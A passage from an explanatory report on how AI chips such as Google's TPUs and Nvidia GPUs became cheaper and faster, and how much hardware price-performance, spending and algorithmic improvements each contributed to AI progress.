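Weights of 0.50, −0.20 and 0.03 become 127, −51 and 8. Converting 8 back gives 0.0315, an error of about 5 percent. Such errors might build up over a long sentence, so the researchers kept the network's running totals within narrow limits during training and stored them as more precise 16-bit numbers. Training still used full precision.

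The test does not show how much the TPU's design contributed to its speed, because the TPU used 8-bit numbers while the CPUs and the GPU used 32-bit decimals. The TPU was 3.4 times as fast as the two CPUs, and in Google's other test, 8-bit numbers alone sped up the CPU by about as much. A well-written 8-bit program might have brought the CPUs close to the TPU's speed, but Google would still have needed many more CPUs than it could spare.

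### From running networks to training them

Wu and colleagues trained the translation network on different machines, typically running about ten copies at once, each spread over eight GPUs. Google's hardware engineers had already recognised in late 2014, while the first TPU was still in production, that a shortage of training capacity was limiting how many new models the company could produce. Many people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build, but the engineers decided to build one, along with a supercomputer of 256 chips. Google deployed the new chip, TPU v2, in 2017.

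Training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, so 8-bit whole numbers were too coarse for it. TPU v2 multiplied numbers in a 16-bit decimal format called BF16. A computer stores a decimal number as a fraction, which holds its digits, and an exponent, which sets its scale. The usual 16-bit format has 10 bits for the fraction and 5 for the exponent, while BF16 has 7 and 8. BF16 can therefore represent far larger and smaller numbers, but with only two or three significant digits. Google's programmers had already used the format to save storage by keeping just the first 16 bits of each 32-bit number. The engineers then found that simpler multipliers built for BF16 gave the same results as the existing software.

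TPU v2 also used high-bandwidth memory, which had first appeared in a gaming card two years earlier. The chip could read 700 gigabytes a second from memory, about 20 times as much as the first TPU. Jouppi told Gartenberg that the designers gave up the last 10 to 20 percent of performance to keep the chip flexible, since nobody knew what neural networks would look like in two to eight years.

The basic design has lasted. By 2025 a TPU supercomputer had 9,216 chips, and Jouppi and colleagues reported in a 2026 review that peak performance had risen 3,600-fold in eight years. A factor of two in that figure comes from comparing 16-bit arithmetic in the old machine with 8-bit arithmetic in the new one. When both are measured in BF16, a 16-bit format, the increase is about 1,800-fold, with 36 times as many chips and each chip about 50 times faster. These figures measure only speed, so they do not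 show how much cheaper each calculation became.

Google also adapted its AI chips to recommendation models, which store a list of numbers for each video, word or user in tables that can be too large for one chip. It added small processors called SparseCores, which fetch entries from memory across the whole machine and take up only about 5 percent of each chip. Google now also uses them to combine results from different chips when it trains and runs language models. But recommendation models did not need as many chips working together as the largest language models do. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that half of eight production programs ran efficiently on about 3,000 chips, while the two recommendation models had scaled to only about 1,000.

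Google trained Gemini 2.5, a frontier model released in 2025, on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, in more than one data centre. The machines did useful work 93 percent of the time, and the rest was lost mainly to failures and recovery. Other companies can also rent TPUs, and by 2024 Anthropic was among the heavy users.

The first TPU also encouraged competitors. According to the 2026 review, Intel spent billions of dollars on two AI chip companies within four months of Google's announcement in May 2016, and venture capitalists put $1.5 billion into 45 start-ups within 18 months. Google employees wrote the review and have reason to stress the TPU's influence. Some of that money would probably have gone into AI chips anyway, since Nvidia's sales already showed there was a market.

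### A translation method becomes a general one

The recurrent network behind Google's 2016 translation system could not make full use of parallel chips, because it had to finish one word before starting the next. A layer can use context better if it reads a sentence in both directions, but the next layer then has to wait until both readings are complete. So Wu and colleagues used such a layer only at the bottom of the network. Using them throughout would have kept only two GPUs busy for each copy of the network instead of eight.

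In 2017 a group of Google researchers that included Noam Shazeer introduced the Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. They presented it as a better way to translate, and partly as one that took less computation to train. It relied on attention, which Wu and colleagues had already used to help each word of a translation draw on the relevant parts of the original. But the Transformer dropped recurrence, which processes words one after another. During training, the computer already has the complete correct translation, so without recurrence it can work on all the words at once in a few large matrix multiplications.

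Shazeer says in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that "the algorithms are following the hardware." Modern chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can move data. To multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, a chip reads 2 million numbers but does a billion multiplications with them. Doubling the width and height of the matrices quadruples the data and increases the arithmetic eightfold. Methods that use large matrices therefore get more computation done on the same chip, which fits Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery.

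According to the 2026 review, Transformers made up 21 percent of Google's production neural-network workload 15 months after their publication, 60 percent by 2022 and 74 percent in 2026. Recommendation models fell from 61 percent in 2016 to about 25 percent in 2022. These shares come from different generations of TPU, and the 2016 figure covers only inference, so the direction of change is more reliable than its exact size.

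Translation was a good problem for developing a method like the Transformer because researchers had millions of sentences with human translations, an automatic score for quality and a popular service that could use the improvements. Without translation, they might still have arrived at something similar through other work on language, since predicting the next word needs no translated text and suits the same chips.

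### Did Reels pay for Llama?

Recommendation models also used more processor cycles in Facebook's large data centres than any other kind of model, according to Acun, Murphy and colleagues (2020) in *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale*. Yet Facebook was slow to adopt AI chips on a large scale. The models' tables often did not fit in a GPU's memory, and until 2022 the company, by then called Meta, ran most of its AI on CPUs, according to Reuters (2023).

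In Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive says the company was trying to catch up with TikTok by recommending short videos, called Reels, from people its users did not follow. This raised the number of posts Meta might show each user from thousands to hundreds of millions, and it did not have enough GPUs to train the recommendation models. Zuckerberg decided to order enough for Reels and other recommendations, then double the order in case something else came up. He says ordering the extra GPUs turned out to be a very good decision once Meta began building large language models.

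In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta (2022) told investors that AI capacity would account for nearly all the growth in its capital spending the next year. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022), its finance chief named Feed, Reels and advertising among the main uses. Reuters reports that in 2022 Meta cancelled a large deployment of its own inference chip and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs, though it cites only one source for the order. In February 2023, Meta's new finance chief said that "basically all" its AI capacity was going to ads, feeds and Reels.

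The link to Llama, Meta's family of language models, is weaker. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta trained the first two generations on a separate research cluster and moved training to its production clusters for Llama 3. The largest version of Llama 3 used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Some of those may have come from the 2022 order, but neither Zuckerberg's account nor the paper says so, and none of this evidence shows that GPUs used for Reels later trained Llama.

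Meta could not simply have switched a recommendation system to training language models either. It was used to training many models on relatively few GPUs each, but language models meant fewer, enormous jobs, so it had to rethink its hardware, software and networks (Meta, 2024). Some of the earlier work still helped. Reuters reports that the move to GPUs had already forced Meta to redesign its data centres, with liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the network capacity. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had two clusters of 22,000 to 24,000 GPUs each for its largest models, and that its whole fleet was due to reach 350,000 by the end of the year. The two clusters would make up about 13 percent of that fleet, and much of the rest was for recommending posts and videos.

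Reels therefore gave Meta a reason to buy GPUs early and build data centers for them. No existing service needed the extra half of the order. Zuckerberg was betting on a future use for large models, and Meta's already profitable business paid for the extra GPUs.

### How ordinary were these uses?

Recommending videos is clearly a non-frontier use of chips, because its purpose is not to build the most capable AI. Speech recognition is harder to classify, because the networks that cut errors around 2010 were among the most advanced of their time, and the people who worked on them also did basic research on deep learning. But a few years later, speech recognition was an ordinary phone feature. Google's translation network likewise matched or beat the best published results in 2016, then became a service people used to read foreign websites.

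Google did frontier research when it trained new speech and translation networks, but the first TPU was worthwhile because Google expected to run finished networks for the public. The six such networks in Google's test had between 5 million and 100 million weights, while an experimental network that Le and colleagues built in 2011 had a billion parameters. The chip later became useful for frontier research as well. Google's AlphaGo ran on TPUs in 2016 when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

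Much of this benefit stayed inside Google, which paid for the chip and used it for both purposes. Only what others gained, for example by copying the design or learning from Google's papers, counts as a spillover. Speech recognition soon stopped being essential, since by 2016 ranking and recommendation alone made up more than half of the TPU's work. A laboratory that had none of these services and only wanted to build the most capable network would have had little reason to order 100,000 inference chips in 2015, because it could have trained its networks on GPUs, as Google was still doing.

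## How fast computing has become cheaper, and how much of that volume explains

Gaming cards and TPUs each brought a sudden jump in the computing power that AI developers could afford. Chips also became cheaper between such jumps, and the pace of that decline tests the learning argument. If practice at making chips explains why prices fell, output must have grown fast enough to account for how quickly they fell.

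### From adding machines to processors

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers. He measured their performance relative to a person calculating by hand, who scores 1 if they add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. Performance had risen from manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. This factor is only a rough guide because the tasks used to measure performance changed from addition alone to whole sets of modern programs.

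Nearly all of the improvement in computing came after 1940. Nordhaus (2001) estimates in *The Progress of Computing* that computing improved perhaps tenfold over the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year, doubling every 1.6 years.

A simple learning curve fits the early record poorly. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers had made about 110 calculating machines by 1850 and 910,000 by 1920, or 13 doublings. If each doubling had cut the cost of a machine by 20 percent, that cost would have fallen about 18-fold. The cost of calculation fell less than that, partly because a clerk still had to enter the numbers. It then fell far faster when engineers replaced gears with vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, none of which came from practice at making adding machines.

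*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continued the record to 2022. CPU price-performance rose by about 57 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 23 percent from 2005 to 2015 and only 3 percent after that. (The paper's tables give these rates in base-10 logarithms, which look much smaller.) The 3 percent figure is an average of four tests. Costs went up on one of them, and the other three average about 9 percent. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and fit more of them on a chip without using more power. When that stopped, heat prevented them from continuing to raise chip speeds. Growth in GPU price-performance slowed less, from 39 percent a year before 2015 to 21 percent after.

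### The GPU record

In 2022 the research organisation Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It estimated that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.24 to 2.72. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Among the 26 GPU models that AI researchers commonly used, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. That sample was too small to rule out the slower rate, and Epoch suspected that the rates differed only because laboratories had started buying better cards.

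*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. Speed per dollar of launch price rose by 41 percent a year on 16-bit numbers and 31 percent a year on 32-bit numbers.

For its newest data, Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by the total spending on them, so chips that sold more count for more. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, this measure of price-performance rose by 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36 to 66 percent.

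| Source | Sample | Speed per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, newest data | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Operations × length in bits | 1.7 years |

The last figure is the best guide to how much computing power AI developers have recently been getting for their money, but it covers only three years, and the gains were uneven. Price-performance rose by just 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the data had ended 18 months earlier, progress would have seemed to have almost stopped.

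### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from how the studies treat number length. A chip can usually do twice as many calculations a second when the numbers are half as long. Epoch AI's 2022 study gives its main results for 32-bit numbers. For the 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures, it found a doubling time of about 2.3 years, not significantly different from the 32-bit result. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit trend includes the gains from each feature Nvidia added, first circuits for 16-bit arithmetic and then special units for multiplying matrices. Another Epoch estimate has 16-bit speed per dollar growing only 30 percent a year, because it tracked those special units separately and covered 170 devices from many makers.

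In its newest series, Epoch AI multiplies each operation by its length in bits, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. This removes most, but not all, of the effect. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300 chip can do 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, where the usual rule would give twice as many. More than half of the spending in late 2025 went on the GB300, a version of the same chip that Epoch rates at 2.33 times the value of an H100. For a developer who needs 8-bit numbers, the GB300 would be worth about 1.5 times as much as an H100, less than the 1.76 times for the earlier GB200. Scoring the GB300 by its 8-bit performance would cut the total gain since early 2023 from about 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold.

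Prices are uncertain as well. Nvidia seldom publishes them for data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis, and they did not adjust for inflation. Without that adjustment, the growth rate in Epoch's series falls from 49 to 45 percent. Epoch also values Google's TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, without the margin that Nvidia's customers pay. That is one reason the TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as the GB300.

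A chip's purchase price leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings (Our World in Data, *GPU computational performance per dollar*, 2025). Rental prices include these costs and the owner's profit, so they can change for reasons unrelated to chips. Coyle and Hampton adjusted Amazon's server rental prices for speed and found that they fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the British market. Rental prices can also rise while chips improve, as they did for AI chips in 2026.

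All of these GPU studies use the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, which few programs reach, often because they have to wait for memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed at which GPUs can read their memory, per dollar, rose by only 8 percent a year, doubling in about nine years. A program that spends most of its time fetching weights would have gained much less than the table suggests. But better software and better links between chips can bring programs closer to the peak. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the peak 8-bit speed of its chips had grown 2.6-fold.

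### Where the speed came from

Nvidia has promoted a much faster trend, known as Huang's law after its chief executive. A version from 2024 has AI performance rising a thousandfold in eight years. It compares the P100 of 2016, which could do 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this mixes number formats, and that numbers cannot go on getting shorter. The comparison is still useful for a rough breakdown of the gain:

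| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| 4-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones | 4 |
| Two large pieces of silicon in place of one | 2 |
| Units for multiplying matrices | about 5 |
| Everything else, including smaller transistors | about 13 |

The first factor applies only to some networks, because the B200 can skip half of the multiplications only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero.

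Nvidia added the matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, in 2017. Each of the first ones could do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle, while an ordinary core does one of each. AMD's best data-centre chip of that year had no such units. It was about as fast as Nvidia's on 32-bit numbers, but Nvidia's was 5.1 times faster on 16-bit numbers. The factor of 5 comes from this comparison.

A 13-fold gain in eight years is a doubling every 2.2 years, close to Moore's law. Smaller transistors probably account for most of it, but the row also includes the effects of higher clock speeds, greater power consumption and the larger tensor cores of later chips. Smaller transistors also made room for those tensor cores. A better breakdown would require knowing how much of each chip's area goes to each kind of circuit, which manufacturers rarely publish.

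Some of these gains cost buyers much more than others. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, but each additional piece of silicon must be manufactured in full. From 2007 to 2025, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest chips rose by 69 percent a year, while their launch prices rose by 23 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher prices offset about two-fifths of the gain in speed.

The latest jump in price-performance owed little to smaller transistors, because Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips use versions of the same TSMC process generation. Phone and computer buyers helped pay for that process, but their contribution to the jump was limited because Nvidia developed tensor cores and 4-bit arithmetic mainly for neural networks. Gamers contributed indirectly to the first tensor cores, since gaming was still Nvidia's largest business in 2017 and helped pay its engineers.

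### How much output the learning curve would need

In the foundry study by Goldberg and colleagues, each doubling of experience lowered the cost of a wafer by about 22 percent. At that rate, halving the cost takes 2.8 doublings, or 6.9 times the cumulative output. If price-performance doubles every T years and experience is the only cause, cumulative output must grow each year by a factor of

6.9^(1/T)

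Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. For production experience alone to explain that, cumulative output would have to grow 3.1-fold each year, or between 2.3-fold and 4.0-fold given the uncertainty in the estimate. No industry could keep up such growth for long. Epoch calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch but is about 200 times as powerful, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. For experience alone to achieve that in nine years, cumulative output would have had to grow about 24,000-fold.

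Actual output grew more slowly than the formula requires. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Cumulative spending since the start of 2023, a rough proxy for the amount of silicon produced, grew 2.2-fold during 2025. At a 22 percent learning rate, that growth would raise price-performance by 33 percent, compared with the trend of 49 percent.

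Even this estimate overstates the effect of learning, because it leaves out AI chips sold before 2023 and the phone and computer chips made on the same production lines. With those included, experience would have started much higher and grown by a smaller percentage. If a foundry's total experience grew by 20 percent a year, the gain from learning would be only 7 percent a year.

The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown faster, by 2.5 times a year since 2024 and about 6 times in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But part of that growth comes from each chip getting faster, which is the improvement the learning curve is supposed to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled. The factories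 gained practice only from the increase in the number of chips, because the extra speed of each chip came from its designers.

The 22 percent also refers to the cost of a wafer of a given type, not the cost of a calculation. If a wafer carries faster chips at the same cost, calculation becomes cheaper, but the foundry study records no improvement. Learning curves for transistors or memory include such gains and are much steeper. The exponents Lafond and colleagues estimated imply a learning rate of 44 percent for transistors and 38 percent for DRAM. At the transistor rate, cumulative output would have to grow only 62 percent a year to match the current trend.

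Those steeper rates include the effects of everything else that improved while production was growing. DRAM prices fell by about 36 percent a year over 37 years, while cumulative output grew by 89 percent a year. At the 20 percent rate that Irwin and Klenow found within a single generation of memory chips, this growth would have lowered prices by only 18 percent a year. New chip generations probably account for much of the difference.

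Milk is an extreme example of how such a rate can mislead. In Lafond and colleagues' data, a measure of milk producers' performance improved by 2 percent a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7 percent. Under Wright's law, those figures imply a learning rate of 83 percent, which can hardly come from practice alone.

### Forecasting from output and from the calendar

Lafond and colleagues also tested whether production figures improve forecasts. They used 51 products and technologies, including transistors, DRAM, hard disks, energy technologies, consumer goods and many chemicals. For each one, they estimated the trend from six years of past data and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead without using later cost data. They then moved the six-year window forward and repeated the process. The time-trend forecasts used only past costs. The forecasts from Wright's law also used the true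 figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have had.

Despite the advantage of knowing output, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend. When one method overestimated a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. For chips, knowing output barely helped. The typical unpredicted yearly change in the logarithm of transistor cost was 0.24 with the time trend and 0.23 with Wright's law. For DRAM, it was 0.38 with both.

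Lafond and colleagues also give a formula for how far wrong a time-trend forecast is likely to be. In its simplest version, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, K is the typical size of an unpredicted yearly change, and m is the number of yearly changes that the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets covers surprises still to come, and the second covers mistakes in the estimated trend. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the terms are 10 and 20, so most of the expected squared error comes from the short history. With K at 0.24, the typical error in a ten-year forecast of transistor costs is then a factor of about 3.7. With 37 yearly changes, it drops to about 2.4. A trend estimated from three years of AI chip sales is a weak basis for predicting the 2030s.

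For most of these products, cumulative output grew so smoothly that the two laws can't be told apart, so the near tie doesn't show that experience has no effect. Lafond and colleagues say that the causal link from production to cost is not established. They also took their products from earlier research on learning curves, so the sample may favour technologies that fit Wright's law well.

### The research behind the trend

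Companies had to employ more and more people to keep chip costs falling. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. By that formula, a research workforce of the early-1970s size would now need at least 36 years for a doubling that takes two years under Moore's law.

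Without phones and games, chip companies would have had fewer customers. They paid for much of their research out of sales, so the time trend itself would probably have slowed. If the remaining revenue had supported half as many researchers, the next doubling would have taken four years instead of two. After that, the delay might have grown less quickly, because an industry that had made less progress would still have had some of the easier improvements left to make.

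Governments or a few rich companies might have replaced some of the lost money, but they would have had to increase their spending for decades. Denser transistors also account for only part of the progress in AI chips. Tensor cores and lower-precision number formats contributed too, and they required separate design work.

Design is the easiest of the three causes to isolate, because companies sometimes sell chips with and without a feature in the same year, as Nvidia and AMD did in 2017. The direct effect of production is harder to measure, but at a 22 percent learning rate it is too small to explain recent gains on its own. Its indirect effect, through research, may well be larger. Nobody has separated that effect from the passage of time, because sales, research staff and chip performance rose together for most of the industry's history.

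## How cheaper computing turned into more capable AI

Cheaper computing improves AI only if developers use the savings to train better models. Since about 2010, developers have increased their spending on computing much faster than its price has fallen, and they have learned to get more from each calculation. Cheaper hardware therefore directly accounts for only part of AI's progress. It also contributed indirectly by helping researchers find better methods and produce early results that attracted funding.

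### Splitting the growth into parts

The compute that goes into training a model is the product of four quantities:

training compute = spending on chips × price-performance × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips actually reach, such as the 40 percent assumed earlier.

Because these quantities multiply, it is easiest to compare their growth by counting doublings. Suppose training compute grows eightfold because spending quadruples and price-performance doubles. Eightfold growth is three doublings, of which spending supplied two and cheaper hardware one, so the hardware's share is a third. In general,

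share of cheaper hardware = log(growth in price-performance) / log(growth in training compute)

### Before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of more than 120 milestone AI systems and found that its growth sped up sharply around 2010.

| Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
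| All, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Ordinary-sized, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Very large, from September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |

The first rate is close to Moore's law and slightly below the 55 percent a year that Nordhaus estimates for growth in computer power between 1940 and 2001. Better computers can therefore account for all of the growth in those decades, as one would expect if budgets barely changed. A laboratory that spends the same amount every year gets more compute only when computers get cheaper. Even if its budget had grown by 5 percent a year while price-performance grew by 48 percent, cheaper hardware would have supplied 89 percent of the growth in its compute.

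The very large systems began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. Large companies trained them, and Sevilla and colleagues presume that bigger budgets made this possible. The group's slower growth in compute may be due to chance, since it has only 16 systems and the researchers used their judgement to choose them. The choice of systems also strongly affected earlier analyses. One, based on 15 systems, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, while another found that growth had almost stalled between 2018 and 2020.

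Training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2010 and 2022, or about 25 times in all. GPU price-performance doubled about every two and a half years, which accounts for five of those doublings, or a fifth. But that trend covers only GPUs, so it leaves out the gain from first switching from CPUs. If the switch made calculation 40 times cheaper, as the Swiss experiment on handwritten digits suggests, it added more than five further doublings and raised the hardware's share to about two-fifths. That share is probably near the upper limit, since some researchers had already switched by 2010 and many networks gained less than 40-fold.

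### Where the compute comes from now

Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, mostly because of higher spending. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI has estimated how fast chip speed, the number of chips and the length of training runs have grown. The shares below are calculated from those rates and add up to 101 percent because of rounding.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share |
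|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Length of training run | 1.53-fold | 33% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch measured directly, because Epoch does not have all three figures for every model. Utilisation seems to have risen by about 10 percent a year, but Epoch has estimates for only 22 models and left utilisation out of the breakdown.

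The first row overstates the contribution of cheaper hardware because faster chips usually cost more. If a chip's speed rises by 41 percent a year and its price by 10 percent, price-performance improves by only 28 percent a year and accounts for 19 percent of the growth instead of 27 percent.

The price-performance studies can be used to estimate more directly how much cheaper hardware contributed to the 4.4-fold annual growth in training compute. Price-performance for Nvidia's data-centre chips improved 31 percent a year at 32-bit precision, which would account for 18 percent of that growth. The 16-bit rate of 41 percent a year gives a share of 23 percent. Epoch's newest rate of 49 percent a year, which covers only 2023 to 2025, gives 27 percent.

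Company spending figures give a similar range. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, cheaper hardware accounts for 22 percent of the growth in the compute Anthropic buys and 27 percent for OpenAI. These budgets cover far more than training, but they suggest that the estimate of one-fifth to one-quarter does not depend on a single dataset.

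A share of 23 percent still has a large effect over time. If the computation a dollar buys grows 41 percent a year, computation becomes 31 times cheaper in ten years. A developer who spent the same money without that gain would end the decade with 1/31 of the compute. With compute growing 4.4-fold a year, that developer would be about 2.3 years behind.

Developers cannot keep making progress by lengthening training runs much further. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. The limit exists because a developer who starts later can use better chips, better methods and a larger budget. If together these make each day of training four times as productive every year, a run of L years that must finish by a fixed date achieves an amount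 proportional to L × 4^(−L). This is greatest when L is 1/ln 4 years, or nearly nine months.

### What better algorithms added

Researchers have also learned to do more with each FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year over roughly a decade. The Transformer alone brought a gain equal to nearly two years of that progress. Even so, according to the paper, growth in compute probably contributed more than better algorithms did.

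A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much a model gains from extra compute and b measures the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three LLaMA families, since each family shares the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

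e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

so algorithms improved about sixfold a year. The uncertainty is very large, mainly because the families disagree about k. The first two give estimates of fivefold and fourfold, the third gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain at all to 50-fold.

Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, 4.4-fold growth in compute supplies 0.25 of these and better algorithms supply the remaining 0.30. Dividing the compute part further, with price-performance growing 41 percent a year, gives the direct contribution of cheaper hardware to AI's progress:

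| Source of progress | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.41-fold | 10% |
| Spending, running time and utilisation | 3.1-fold | 35% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 55% |

If algorithms improved only threefold a year, cheaper hardware's share would be 13 percent. It would range from 23 percent with no algorithmic progress to 6 percent with a 50-fold improvement a year.

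Developers also attribute most of the progress to algorithms. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) says in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this total includes the later stages of training, though a commenter there notes that the largest models may still have used more. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of progress.

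Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Most developers keep such figures secret, but if outsiders have overestimated other companies' compute too, training compute has grown by less than 4.4-fold a year. Cheaper hardware would then account for a larger share of that growth, 31 percent if the true rate is threefold. Better algorithms would also account for more of the gain in capability, since developers would have reached the same capability with less compute.

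Much of the recent improvement came after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's o3 predicted text less well than GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. The companies used different text and test settings, so small differences mean little. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so at least some of these gains required more of it.

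Estimates are much higher for a developer catching up with an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This figure measures something different from the sixfold estimate, and it depends heavily on the starting point. If the first model to reach a level used compute wastefully, progress looks very fast once an efficient model matches it.

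### Improvements that need large scale

Splitting AI progress between compute and algorithms assumes that each would have grown in the same way without the other. This may be wrong, because some algorithms help much more when compute is plentiful. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP, and its advantage doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. At 10^23 FLOP it is 80 times as efficient. Someone who measured progress as compute grew over this range would record an eightfold gain in algorithms, even though the design had not changed.

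Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every model size tested. Combined, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

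The move from LSTMs to Transformers saved more compute when the target for prediction error was harder. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending this trend to the amounts of compute in use by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

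This suggests that much of the steady algorithmic progress researchers had measured was a few inventions becoming more valuable as compute grew. If so, developers with little compute would have gained less than the usual estimates imply. However, the evidence is weakest at the largest scales, which matter most. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while the largest models now have trillions. Some earlier research also found that changing a network's design hardly affects how quickly it improves with compute.

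Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. If the gains depended only on how much compute developers had, cheaper hardware would account for the same share of them as it does of compute growth, and its share of overall progress would rise from 10 to 23 percent. The true share is probably between the two, because algorithmic gains also depended on new ideas such as the Transformer.

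The distinction matters less over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a company that measures its progress from one model to the next. In an example with invented numbers, the company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tested them at the old scale, they would be 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson concludes that scale inflates companies' own estimates only slightly. This is compatible with the results for small models, because compute rises only a few-fold from one model to the next but grew far more over the decade that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

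### Computing power for experiments

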